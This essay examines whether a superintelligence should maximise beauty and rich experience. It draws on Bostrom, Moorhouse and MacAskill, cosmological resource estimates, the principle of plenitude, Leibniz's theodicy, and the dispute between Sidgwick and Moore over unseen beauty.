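# Should a superintelligence maximise beauty and richness of experience?

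## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

The proposal that a superintelligence should maximise beauty and richness of experience is a claim about how best to use the far future. On this view, a good future is one in which our descendants, or their machines, have spread as far through space as physics allows and turned the matter they found into beautiful things, or into minds with deep and varied experiences. The superintelligence is the agent that could do this. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as any intellect that far outdoes the most gifted humans at nearly everything, including scientific discovery, practical wisdom and dealing with other people. It could run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

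Few writers defend the whole idea, and its parts have separate histories. As an argument it runs like this:

1. Beauty, or rich experience, has intrinsic value.
2. More of it is always better.
3. It outweighs the other goods, such as freedom or friendship, or else it already includes them.
4. A superintelligence could produce far more of it than anyone else could.
5. So people should build a superintelligence that maximises it.

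The last line is strictly a conclusion, but it needs so much support of its own that it is simpler to count it as a fifth premise.

Hardly anyone accepts all five premises. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore accepted premise 1 in 1903, when he judged a beautiful world better than an ugly one even if nobody would ever see either. Total utilitarians accept premise 2 for welfare in general, which may include the enjoyment of beauty. Friedrich Nietzsche came close to premise 3 when he wrote that existence is justified only as an aesthetic phenomenon. Bostrom accepts premise 4 but would give the machine a different goal. The entrepreneur Elon Musk wants AI to value truth, beauty and curiosity, which is close to premise 5 but adds two other aims.

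### Value and agency

Premises 1 to 3 belong to axiology, the theory of which states of the world are better than others. A person can accept or reject them without having an opinion about machines. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, apart from what it leads to. A park may improve residents' health and raise house prices, but according to premise 1 the beauty of the park, or the experience of walking in it, would have value even if the park improved nothing else.

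Premise 3 is harder to assess than it looks, because the value of a future need not be the sum of the goods in it. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) suggests that this value may behave more like a product of several factors, including happiness, autonomy and diversity. In the paper's toy model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score is one half, but the expected product is only 1/32, and a single factor near zero brings the whole product near zero. If beauty and autonomy are both factors in such a product, a universe with all possible beauty and no autonomy is worth nothing, and Premise 3 is false however highly one rates beauty.

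Premises 4 and 5 concern who could bring about the best state and who ought to. Premise 4 is easier to defend. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop self-reproducing interstellar probes and fine-grained control of mood and emotion, and he pointed out that an artificial mind costs almost nothing to copy apart from the hardware. These are roughly the tools needed to reach distant matter, design the experiences and then multiply them, as the proposal requires. He thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could bring about "almost any possible outcome". He inferred this from superior planning and foreseeable technology, and someone who doubts that intelligence converts so easily into power will also doubt premise 4.

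A person can accept premises 1 to 4 and still reject premise 5. Moorhouse and MacAskill set up a scale on which extinction has the value 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach has the value 1. A future scores one half if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They add that someone can rank every outcome on such a scale without holding that people should always bring about the best one. For example, someone might believe that a cosmos full of beauty would be the best outcome, but that nobody may seize other people's share of the cosmos to make it.

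The goal itself could also be wrong. Bostrom argued that an agent with one definite top goal will not rationally exchange it for another, because the exchange would be a loss by the standard of its present goal. A mistake in the goal would therefore tend to persist. He warned of a "false utopia", a state that looks desirable to us now but in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. A universe of beauty and nothing else would fit that description if premise 3 is false. He recommended making friendliness the top goal, meaning philanthropic concern for all humans and probably for many other sentient creatures. He also suggested that people unsure how to rank outcomes could put off the question by asking the machine to estimate what they would have concluded after thinking about it for a very long time. That option seems open even to someone fairly confident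 of premises 1 to 3.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a later paper by Bostrom, moves further from the idea of a lone maximiser. Bostrom thinks human civilisation is probably not alone but part of a wider "cosmic host" that may have its own norms. We may then have reason to create a superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen, and insisting that our own norms prevail at all costs "may be objectionable and unwise". Such an agent could still care a great deal about beauty, but it would not treat its neighbours' norms as mere obstacles to acquiring raw material.

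### Three versions of the good

"Beauty and rich experience" can mean quite different things, and the differences would become clear if a superintelligence had to decide what to do with a galaxy. In this example, the superintelligence is a steward, an agent that manages resources for the sake of some good and not for its own benefit.

On the **object version** of the proposal, beautiful things are good whether or not anyone experiences them. A superintelligence would therefore be making good use of a galaxy if it moved the stars into extraordinarily beautiful rings and braids, even if it put no minds there and made sure no one ever looked.

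Or it might take the stars apart and build machinery that runs a single ecstatic experience of beauty, the same one in every detail, as many times as the matter allows. The **experience version** locates the good in the conscious enjoyment of beauty, so it gives the sculpted galaxy no value and this one an enormous amount. (If the ecstasy is not ecstasy *at* anything beautiful, only someone who values pleasure as such has reason to be impressed.)

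The superintelligence might instead fill the galaxy with minds that differ from one another, hearing different music or having senses and interests no human has had. On the **variety version**, a world is better when it contains many different kinds of good experience, so this galaxy is better than the repetitive one even if each of its experiences is slightly less good on its own. If both galaxies contain the same number of experiences, and the repeated experience is worth 100 while the varied ones average 99, the repetitive galaxy is one per cent better on the experience version. The varied galaxy can still be much better on the variety version.

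Experiential richness is the complexity, depth and variety of conscious experience, as distinct from its pleasantness. A mourner listening to a requiem may have an experience that is both very rich and miserable. A superintelligence that maximised richness alone would have no reason to prevent such misery, which is presumably not what most supporters of the proposal want.

Much of the disagreement between the versions is about welfarism, the view that the value of a world depends only on how well its inhabitants fare. The sculpted galaxy has no inhabitants, so a welfarist cannot accept the object version. A welfarist's view of the experience version depends on their theory of wellbeing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill list the main ones. Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists of positive and negative conscious experience, so enjoying beauty counts only to the extent that it feels good. Objective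 list theories add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Preference theories count whatever gives people what they want. At present these theories have similar practical implications, since money, health and education promote wellbeing under all of them. Their implications differ for a civilisation that can design minds from scratch. A future of blissful "happiness machines" with no growth or autonomy may be close to ideal for a hedonist and a near-total loss for an objective list theorist.

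The variety version is also hard to reconcile with welfarism, though less so. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft in which MacAskill defends a variety theory, distinguishes welfarism in spirit from *formal* welfarism, which holds that the welfare levels in a world are all the information needed to evaluate it. Formal welfarism therefore implies that two worlds with identical lists of welfare levels are equally good, whether the lives in them are copies or all different. Someone who values variety for its own sake must reject formal welfarism, but can still hold that value depends only on facts about beings with welfare.

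The best-known formally welfarist theory is the total view, on which the better world is the one with the greater sum of welfare. If a steward has a fixed stock of resources *R*, and the most efficient kind of life yields welfare *v* per unit of resources, then the most welfare any arrangement can yield is *R* × *v*, and the steward reaches that maximum by producing only the most efficient kind of life. For a hedonist, the result is hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Some writers call it "utilitronium", as does Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), which contrasts a cosmos made of it with a future of "intelligent bliss". A future that consists almost wholly of copies is a monoculture. Nearly all existing population theories favour one, which Forethought's draft treats as a problem for those theories.

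### How much there is to use

Many goals besides maximising beauty would lead an agent to seek more resources. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), which considers what an old and powerful civilisation would do in order to explain why we see no aliens, assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. If value lies in states of the world, producing those states takes matter and energy. A civilisation devoted to happiness would make as many very happy minds as it could, and one devoted to knowledge would build processors and storage. If value lies in actions, acting uses resources too. Bostrom had already imagined a superintelligence turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. We therefore can't infer that a goal is noble from the fact that it would lead an agent to want the whole universe.

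The expansion of space will eventually cut the distant parts of an intergalactic civilisation off from one another. A civilisation that valued only knowledge shared by all its members would gain little from settling galaxies it would lose contact with. But if what counts is "the happiness or beauty of local entities", as Sandberg and colleagues put it, settling more galaxies would still add value, because a galaxy's beauty doesn't depend on contact with the others. On the proposal's own terms, the steward therefore has reason to keep settling galaxies up to the physical limit.

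In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculates that a signal leaving Earth now at the speed of light can eventually reach any galaxy currently within 16.5 billion light years, and none beyond. He calls this sphere the affectable universe. It contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can observe, and it contains fewer galaxies as time passes. His calculation depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and he says a different model could require a new analysis.

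Ships travel more slowly than light, so an actual civilisation would reach less. Armstrong and Sandberg argued in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation that already spans the stars would find it relatively simple to launch a project to settle even the entire reachable universe. The table combines galaxy counts from that paper, as relayed in a forum post, *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, with masses that Sandberg and colleagues later estimated using the paper's assumptions.

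| Extent of expansion | Distance (billion light years) | Mass in stars (kg) | Total mass (kg) | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supercluster | 0.3 | 2.74 × 10⁴⁵ | 3.31 × 10⁴⁷ | not given |
| At 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 5.23 × 10⁴⁸ | 6.31 × 10⁵⁰ | 116 million |
| At 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 3.47 × 10⁴⁹ | 4.19 × 10⁵¹ | 762 million |
| At 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 1.88 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.27 × 10⁵² | 4.13 billion |

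About 85 per cent of the total is dark matter, which might supply energy but probably could not be made into anything like a mind or a sculpture. Even counting stars alone, the fastest expansion gains almost 70,000 times as much as staying in a single supercluster. Moorhouse and MacAskill count more galaxies in the affectable universe, 20 billion. The extra distance explains only part of the gap, since it would raise 4.13 billion to a little under 8 billion. The rest presumably comes from different assumptions about how densely galaxies lie. Nothing below depends on which count is right.

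Sandberg and colleagues also made the disputed claim that a civilisation could perform some 10³⁰ times more computation by waiting until the universe is very cold. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that today's universe is full of systems that can absorb a computer's waste entropy, so a civilisation has no reason to wait before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up. Their objection does not affect the table of masses. They note that the same physics would apply to goals other than computing, such as "galactic-scale art projects".

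Whether any of this scale matters depends on how one reads premise 2. "More is always better" allows each addition to count for less than the one before. The case for taking the whole universe is much stronger on what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a linear view, where twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value. On that view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. A 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would also be better than the certainty of a hundred billion free and happy people in our own solar system. Many people will find that hard to believe. On the alternative, a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling, and it makes sense to secure enough of a good without maximising it. Bennett and colleagues close with a half-joking hope of this sort, that a civilisation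 busy using up the universe would keep a few stars and supernovae as public art, which would take a small fraction of the total resources.

A ceiling on value does not by itself remove the demand for resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if the ceiling applies to the value of the universe as a whole, our part of the universe is probably so small a share of the total that it covers only a tiny, almost straight stretch of the smooth curve. The steward would then behave as if value were linear in resources. A ceiling justifies stopping once there is enough only if it applies to the difference that humanity makes, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think views of that kind have serious problems.

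For a linear maximiser, small errors in the theory of value cause very large losses. The best use of matter might be a planet with a very long history, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, and the steward will copy whichever is best wherever it can. With 20 billion galaxies at stake, an arrangement one per cent worse than the best wastes as much value as 200 million galaxies could have held. The object and experience versions differ by far more than one per cent, since on the experience version a universe full of sculpture has no value if there is no one to experience it.

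## Beauty as the justification of the whole world, from Plotinus to Nietzsche

Philosophers and theologians have long asked what a perfectly good being with unlimited power would create. One influential answer was that it would create every kind of thing that could exist. The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy traced this answer from Plato to the Romantics in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) and called it the principle of plenitude. The principle is an ancestor of the variety version of the proposal. Its defenders had to explain why a being that could fill the world with the best kind of thing would create any other kind, and why the world contains so much misery.

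### The principle of plenitude

Strickland's *Leibniz Reinterpreted* (2006) traces the idea to Plato's *Timaeus*, in which a divine craftsman makes the world by copying the Forms, the perfect patterns of every kind of thing. The craftsman is good and therefore free of jealousy, so he wants everything to be as much like himself as possible, and he leaves no Form uncopied. Later Platonists concluded that a creator who left out a possible kind of thing would be jealously denying the world its completeness. Plotinus, who taught in Rome in the third century, thought that the world flows necessarily from its divine source and that the flow cannot stop until everything possible exists, so that "this universe holds everything". Peter Abelard argued in the twelfth century that God could not make more or better things than he does, because it would be jealous or unjust to have the power and hold back.

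These arguments appeal to generosity. Thomas Aquinas, a century after Abelard, gave a reason more directly about variety. He held that God freely creates to communicate his own goodness, and that many different finite natures can represent that infinite goodness better than any single one can. A stone is a poor likeness of God, but it may resemble him in some way that an angel does not.

In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) quote a remark by Aquinas that they take from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Aquinas grants that an angel is better than a stone, but denies that a pair of angels must therefore be better than one angel together with one stone. This leaves open which pair is better. Suppose an angel by itself is worth 10 and a stone 1. Simple addition gives 20 for the two angels and 11 for the mixed pair. The mixed pair would be better if having two kinds of thing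 added more than 9, or if a second angel added less than 1. Someone can agree with Aquinas that values do not simply add up and still think that the variety a stone brings is worth far less than 9.

A universe that contains everything might also be disordered. Medieval thinkers addressed this by combining plenitude with Aristotle's idea of continuity, arranging all kinds of being on a scale without gaps, from inanimate bodies through plants and animals to pure intellects. This "great chain of being" gives each kind its place, but it does not remove violence from the world. Plotinus had already asked how a rational plan could include animals devouring each other and men attacking each other.

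### Leibniz's best combination

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) modified the idea of plenitude he inherited. He thought that some possible things cannot exist in the same world as others, so even God cannot create everything possible. He called things that can exist together *compossible*. In his account, God compares infinitely many complete worlds, each with its whole history, and creates the best one. Strickland calls Leibniz's universe a "rather poor cousin" of the universes of Plotinus and Abelard, since it leaves out nearly everything that might have existed.

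In *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), Leibniz wrote that the most perfect world is "at the same time the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena". The hypotheses are the basic decrees by which God runs the world, and the phenomena are what it contains. In a later summary, he described the best plan as the one that combines the greatest variety with the greatest order.

Order alone would not pick out any particular world, because every world has some order. Leibniz illustrated this with dots jotted on paper at random. Some line that follows a constant rule will always pass through all the dots in the order they were made. In modern terms, a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through any ten dots, provided no two lie directly above one another. But a rule that needs ten numbers to describe ten dots doesn't simplify anything. If the dots lie on a parabola, three numbers are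 enough, even for a million dots. Leibniz's best world is like the parabola, in that a few simple rules produce an enormous number of events.

Scholars disagree about whether simplicity and richness compete in Leibniz's best world. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought they do, since a world whose only animal is the amoeba has simpler laws than ours. On his reading, God looks for the ideal trade-off. Strickland replies that Leibniz's best world is both the simplest and the richest, and that God gets the richness by means of the simplicity. In a letter of 1679, Leibniz compared using less simple laws to building with round stones, which waste more space than they fill. In an essay of 1697, he compared creation to a game in which the player has to fill as much of a board as possible and one definite rule fills the most squares.

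These passages support Strickland. But Leibniz also wrote that simplicity and richness must be in balance, like the cost of a building and the size and beauty one demands of it, which sounds like a trade-off. The dispute would matter to anyone who wanted to give the criterion to a machine, because if simplicity and richness compete, the machine needs a rule for how much of one to give up for the other, and Leibniz did not supply one.

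Leibniz's idea of variety also includes points of view. Every substance, by which he meant something like a mind (often a very dim one), represents the whole universe from its own position, as one city looks different to people standing in different places. The universe is therefore in some way multiplied as many times as there are substances. Strickland finds the same thought in section 58 of the *Monadology*, and takes it to mean that a universe with more unique things in it is more perfect. On this view, experience also counts toward a world's perfection, since the same world becomes richer when more minds perceive it differently.

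In the *Discourse*, Leibniz makes the happiness of minds God's principal aim, but only as far as the general harmony permits. He is therefore not a welfarist, as he would accept some loss of happiness for the sake of a more harmonious whole.

### A thousand copies of Virgil

In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, a selection from his *Theodicy* of 1710, Leibniz used an early argument against repetition to help explain why God allows vice. The sceptic Pierre Bayle had objected that a God with the greatest possible love of virtue would make sure his subjects always practised it. Leibniz answered that virtue is the noblest quality of created things but not the only good one, and that a world of nothing but virtuous, rational creatures would contain less good than ours. He argued that Midas was poorer when he had only gold, and that nobody sensible would stock a library with a thousand well-bound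 copies of Virgil or eat nothing but partridges.

Leibniz held in *The Principles of Philosophy known as Monadology* (1714) that no two things in nature are perfectly alike, so his complaint about the library of Virgils is unlikely to be about exact duplicates. Strickland argues that the passage is about kinds of thing. This seems right, because giving each Virgil a different binding would hardly improve the library. Similarly, a superintelligence that made a trillion blissful minds, each with a slightly different shade of blue in the background, would not answer Leibniz's complaint.

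The argument is weaker for people than for books. A second copy of Virgil is useless to an owner who can already read the first, but a second happy person has a life that is good for her even if someone very like her already exists. Leibniz could ignore this difference to some extent because his God surveys the whole collection, as an owner surveys a library. Without such an observer, one has to claim that variety makes the world better even when it benefits no one in it, as in modern population theories that give weight to variety.

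### Dark patches in the picture

If beauty belongs to the world as a whole, an ugly part need not count against it. Plotinus compared critics of the world to people who know nothing about painting and complain that the colours are not beautiful everywhere. He also likened wars and murders to scenes in a play. Augustine wrote in *The City of God* that dark patches in the right places make a picture beautiful, and that the universe would look beautiful to anyone who could see all of it, even with its sinners, who are ugly in themselves. Leibniz later coined the word "theodicy" for a defence of God's justice in the face of evil, and this kind of defence is called an aesthetic theodicy.

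The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* follows the idea through his career. In 1671 Leibniz told a correspondent that sins are good, meaning harmonious, when taken together with their punishment. He called this view harsh and asked the correspondent not to share it. A dialogue he wrote soon afterwards compares sin to a dissonant chord that adds to the beauty of the piece once it resolves. Aquinas had used a musical comparison too, arguing that improving any one thing in the universe would spoil the proportion of the whole, as overstretching one string ruins the melody of a harp. The *Theodicy* adds a comparison to a trick picture that looks like confusion until one views it from the right angle or in the right mirror.

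Leibniz thought that evils can improve the whole, as a little acid often pleases more than sugar. He also thought that everything in a world is connected, like the water in an ocean, so that nobody could remove the smallest evil without replacing the entire world. If the first claim is right, a creator has a reason to include some evil, whereas the second gives the creator a reason only to tolerate evil that is inseparable from the best world, and the creator would still prefer to do without it.

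Friedrich Nietzsche kept the aesthetic defence of the world but without a good God. In his first book, *The Birth of Tragedy* (1872), he wrote that existence and the world are eternally justified only as an aesthetic phenomenon. He was thinking of Greek tragedy, whose audience delights in the destruction of the hero. Like Leibniz, he also appealed to dissonance in music, which we want to hear although it jars. In his account, the world's suffering is part of a game that a kind of artist behind the world plays for its own pleasure, and human beings are figures in the work more than its audience. He later called this artist an amoral and entirely reckless god. By the time of *The Gay Science* (1882), he claimed only that existence is still bearable as an aesthetic phenomenon.

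Nietzsche's dictum of 1872 makes beauty the only good that can justify the world, but it does not support premise 2. He was asking how anyone could affirm the world that already exists, and a person can be glad of a tragedy without wanting as many tragedies as possible.

### What beauty does for the victims

Voltaire was an enthusiastic optimist in the 1730s, but he later turned against the doctrine. In his poem on the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, he asked whether it would console the dying to hear that other people will rebuild their houses, that the north will grow rich on their losses and that their sufferings are a good under the general laws. In *Candide* (1759), the tutor Pangloss reasons that private misfortunes make up the general good, so the more private misfortunes there are, the better everything is. This is unfair to Leibniz, who thought that God permits only those evils that belong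 to the best plan. The poem's question is harder for Leibniz to answer. When Bayle complained that God could easily have made everyone happy, Leibniz replied that God takes care of the universe, and that if someone is still wicked and unhappy, "it behooved him to be so".

In Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov is willing to suppose that a final harmony will come, in which everyone understands why the suffering had to happen. But after describing children whom adults have tortured, he rejects this harmony as not worth the tears of one such child. He then asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to be the architect of universal happiness if it required torturing one small child, and Alyosha says that he would not. People deciding what a superintelligence should do are in Alyosha's position, because they are choosing what to build, whereas Leibniz asks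 his readers to accept a world that someone else has made.

The philosopher and Episcopal priest Marilyn McCord Adams accepted much of this complaint and remained a Christian. In *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999), she discussed evils so bad that the people who suffer or commit them have reason to doubt whether their lives can be a great good to them on the whole. She argued that God might produce an excellent world and still fail to be good to the individual people in it.

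Adams also distinguished balancing off an evil from defeating it. A larger good balances off an evil simply by outweighing it. To defeat an evil is to give it a place in a larger whole that is good partly because of it, as a dark patch can be part of what makes a picture good. Augustine and Leibniz looked for this defeat in the universe as a whole. Adams required God to bring it about within each sufferer's own life, which for her continues after death. Someone who comes to be close to God might see even her worst suffering as a point of contact with the God who suffered in Christ, and might no longer wish it away. Leibniz had said something similar, that suffering makes the elect imitators of Christ and increases their happiness, but he promised this only to the elect. Adams's answer does meet the victim's complaint, provided that there is a God who can do all this. (Ivan might still object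 that nobody asked the child.)

### Creators with and without limits

In the writer Scott Alexander's story "Answer to Job", God explains to Job why he made a flawed world. He has already made perfectly happy worlds, and copies of perfect bliss would count as the same person over again, so he adds something new by making flawed but worthwhile lives. In a reply to comments on Forethought's draft, MacAskill points out that this God faces no opportunity cost. The alternative to Job's life, which is good on balance, is no life at all, and creating it doesn't stop him from creating anything else. Even a superintelligence would have limits, so we will have to choose between a good life of a new kind and a better life of a familiar kind.

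The same difference applies to the angel and the stone. A creator without limits can make all the angels first and then add a stone, which leaves the world better by 1. Suppose instead that a steward has enough matter for only a thousand things, and that a stone takes as much matter as an angel. Each stone then replaces an angel, at a loss of 9, so the steward should make it only if the variety it adds is worth more than 9. The first stone might add that much, but the hundredth might not. Plato's and Abelard's arguments from generosity do not help here, because leaving out a stone to make room for an angel is not jealous. Aquinas's thought that variety is good in itself can still count in the stone's favour, but the steward has to decide how good variety is.

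Leibniz's God is closer to the steward than Plotinus's source is, because he has to choose between worlds. Choosing one rules out all the others, and the image of the game board suggests that even the best world has limited room, although Leibniz says that "nothing costs God anything", since God has only to decree a world for it to exist. God's choice may still be easier than the steward's. Strickland suggests, on what he admits is indirect evidence, that Leibniz believed the greatest variety of kinds would also bring the greatest number of things. A steward has no reason to expect this, because if one kind of mind runs on less energy than any other, making minds of other kinds leaves energy for fewer minds in total.

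Leibniz's reason for trusting the plan does not apply to a superintelligence either. He admitted that he could not show in detail why a world without sin or unhappiness would be worse than ours. He asked his readers to infer it from the fact that God, whose perfection he thought he could prove, chose this world. No one has a comparable proof about a superintelligence. If its design for a galaxy included a great deal of misery, the misery would be evidence that the design was bad or that the designer had the wrong goal. It would be reckless to assume that the misery would seem justified if we could see the whole design.

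Adams's standard can apply to a steward, but a steward would find it harder to meet than God would, because it could not make life good for people who had already died in misery. It could choose which new minds to create, and on her standard it should not create people who suffer horribly for the sake of the larger composition unless it can make their lives good for them. Suffering-focused ethicists doubt that any later good could make up for the worst suffering. Adams's standard would not rule out all sadness or dissonance. The mourner's grief at the requiem may belong to a life that she is glad to have, which is a better reason to include it than the beauty it adds to a galaxy she will never see.

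## Beauty with and without an observer, 1874 to 1937

In the aesthetic theodicies, God could see the whole picture even if nobody else could. Two Cambridge philosophers later left God out and disagreed about whether beauty would be worth anything if no one could ever see it. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, thought it would not. G. E. Moore, a generation younger, thought it would, though he soon took most of this back. Their dispute is about the object version of the proposal, on which a superintelligence would do good by making a beautiful galaxy that nobody will ever visit.

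### Sidgwick on beauty and happiness

Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874) that nobody would consider it rational to make nature more beautiful if no human being could possibly contemplate the result. He thought that people who call beauty objective usually mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds. He allowed that an artist may give his life to making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them, but held that they are worth making only because someone might contemplate them. A sculpted galaxy would meet this condition as long as travellers could one day reach it, but not after the expansion of space had carried it out of everyone's reach, unless someone lived there.

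This leaves room for the view that contemplating beauty is good in some way that goes beyond pleasure. Sidgwick argued against that view in a later chapter, on ultimate good. (In a supplement of 1877, Sidgwick told his readers that he had considerably modified this chapter since the first edition, so some of the argument may be later than 1874.)

Sidgwick begins by dividing the experience of beauty into three parts. A woman looking at a fine painting has a feeling, is aware of something, and stands in a relation to an ideal of beauty that she takes to be valid for everyone. Awareness by itself seemed to him neither desirable nor undesirable. So if she would give up a more pleasant experience for this one, she must be choosing the relation. If she later learns that her idea of beauty was mistaken, she will think she chose badly. But if she had been choosing only between two states of consciousness,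 no later discovery could have made the choice a bad one.

Sidgwick then gives two reasons for denying that the relation is worth having for its own sake. The first is his own judgement on reflection that when we sit down "in a cool hour", as Bishop Butler put it, we can justify caring about beauty, truth or freedom only by pointing to the happiness of sentient beings. The second is that common opinion praises these things roughly in proportion to the happiness they bring, which he thought obviously true of beauty.

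The second reason is weak. Sidgwick admitted that several cultivated people regard art and knowledge as ends in themselves, and even a perfect correlation between beauty and happiness would not show which of them people value for its own sake. People might enjoy beautiful things partly because they judge them to be good. The first reason is an appeal to intuition, so it will not persuade anyone who reflects calmly and reaches a different conclusion.

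Sidgwick's better argument was that anyone who treats beauty as a second ultimate good, alongside happiness, needs a common standard for comparing them, and must know how much pain to accept for how much beauty. He could neither find nor construct a systematic answer that he thought worth serious consideration. People may manage without one because they rarely face a pure choice between the two, but a superintelligence managing a galaxy's resources would face that choice constantly.

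Sidgwick's theory gives people an indirect reason to pursue beauty for its own sake, because he thought they are happier when they care about things other than happiness. The same reasoning applies to the minds a steward creates, who might live better if they loved music than if they monitored their own pleasure. It doesn't apply to the steward unless the steward would also be happier with such interests.

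### Two worlds nobody will see

Moore replied to Sidgwick in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Sidgwick had said that no one would consider it rational to produce beauty that nobody could contemplate, and Moore answered that he did consider it rational. He asked his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world possible, "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world or could, and no one can enjoy the first or hate the second. Moore still thought it better that the beautiful world should exist than the ugly one, and that we would do well to produce it if we could.

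Moore needed this example only to refute Sidgwick's principle that nothing outside conscious life is ever good in itself, and one exception is enough for that. He conceded that the choice would never arise. In any real choice we have to consider the effects on conscious beings, and he thought that some of those effects always matter more than the mere existence of beauty. He therefore held that we must always postpone pursuing beauty for its own sake when we could equally well attain a greater good.

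That concession leaves almost no case for the sculpted galaxy. A steward that can build mountains can presumably also build minds to enjoy them, and Moore agreed that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it. On his view, the steward should leave a galaxy empty only if it has no better use for the matter. That might be so for material that cannot support minds, or for a region that the last inhabitants are about to leave.

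Moore used the method of isolation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes as asking whether a universe that contained only the thing in question would be good. Nearly everything we know has effects, and we may like a thing for its effects rather than for itself. Imagining the thing alone removes those effects from the judgement. The method suits Moore's belief that a thing's intrinsic value can depend only on its internal properties, a belief some later philosophers rejected.

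It is doubtful that anyone can apply the test to beauty. Readers who try will probably picture the mountains from some particular spot and enjoy the view. They are then comparing a pleasant mental image with a revolting one, but Moore asked about two worlds without spectators.

In the eighteenth century George Berkeley used a similar thought to argue that nobody can conceive of a tree that exists unconceived. Most philosophers think he was wrong, because a person need not be part of what he imagines. I can imagine the Earth before there was life on it, although I am alive. In the same way, Moore's beautiful world has no observers, even when a reader pictures it. This shows that the thought experiment is coherent, but the reader's preference could still come from the mental picture and not from a judgement about the unseen world.

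A few changes to the experiment would help separate the two. The beautiful world could have a beauty no human could picture, such as a pattern in a sense we lack, so that the reader knows only that it is beautiful. The chooser could forget the choice immediately and never learn the result. The ugly world could be merely dull, such as a grey plain. That would be a fairer comparison, because filth disgusts us through its smell and our fear of disease, and neither matters where there is nobody to smell anything or fall ill.

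Some people would probably still prefer the beautiful world after all these changes, other things being equal. That preference might be very slight, since the chooser gives up nothing for it, whereas a steward that sculpts a galaxy gives up whatever else it could have made there. The preference can also be explained without assuming that unseen beauty has value of its own. If many people want the universe to contain beauty, seen or unseen, then someone who thinks that satisfying preferences is good has a reason to make some. Livermore (2024), who values variety of experience in *Valuing Diversity*, sees no moral difference between Moore's two worlds.

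No published experiment seems to have put the two worlds to ordinary people with these precautions. Such an experiment would be useful because Sidgwick made a factual claim about what people consider rational, and Moore rejected it on the basis of his own judgement alone. A survey could show whether people still prefer the beautiful world when they have nothing pretty to look at, though it could not settle whether unseen beauty is good.

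### Wholes and their parts

In the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore used the consciousness of beauty to illustrate his argument that a whole can be worth more or less than its parts would be worth in total if each existed alone. He called such a whole "organic", and philosophers now call it an organic unity.

The numbers below are invented, but they follow Moore's ranking of the cases. The last two cases come from his later chapter on the greatest goods.

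| What exists | Value |
|---|---|
| A beautiful landscape that nobody sees | 1 |
| A bare act of awareness | 0 |
| Admiring awareness of the real landscape, by someone who believes that it is real | 50 |
| Admiring awareness of a landscape that the person knows to be imaginary | 25 |
| The same, by someone who wrongly believes that the landscape is real | 20 |

The landscape is worth 1 and bare awareness of it is worth 0, but together, with the right emotion, they form a whole worth 50. Moore attributed the extra 49 to the whole itself, so the landscape is still worth 1 when someone admires it.

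Moore thought a common argument for hedonism was wrong because something can be necessary for value without containing it. The argument is that all value must be in consciousness, since nearly all of it disappears when consciousness is removed. In the example, removing the awareness lowers the total from 50 to 1. But removing the landscape and the admiration, and leaving only a bare awareness, lowers it from 50 to 0. By the same reasoning, all the value was in the landscape and the admiration, and the two conclusions cannot both be right. Moore made the same point about pleasure in reply to Sidgwick. Perhaps nothing is good without pleasure, but knowledge or beauty might still make a pleasant whole better.

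One can accept these totals but divide them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which the parts change in value when combined, so that the landscape itself becomes worth much more once someone admires it. A maximiser would act the same way on either account, since only the totals affect its choice. More radical critics doubt that organic unities exist, as does *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*. If they are right, the 49 must belong to some part that the example left out. The obvious candidate is the viewer's pleasure, which brings us back to Sidgwick's view.

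### What Moore would have a steward build

Moore set out the greatest goods in the book's sixth chapter, *The Ideal*. He wrote that by far the most valuable things we know are certain states of consciousness, roughly "the pleasures of human intercourse and the enjoyment of beautiful objects". He thought that every public or private duty exists to bring about as much of these as possible. This is close to the proposal's second and third premises, but an important difference is that Moore values affection as well as beauty, and usually more highly. He thought the best thing of all is to love someone who loves good and beautiful things.

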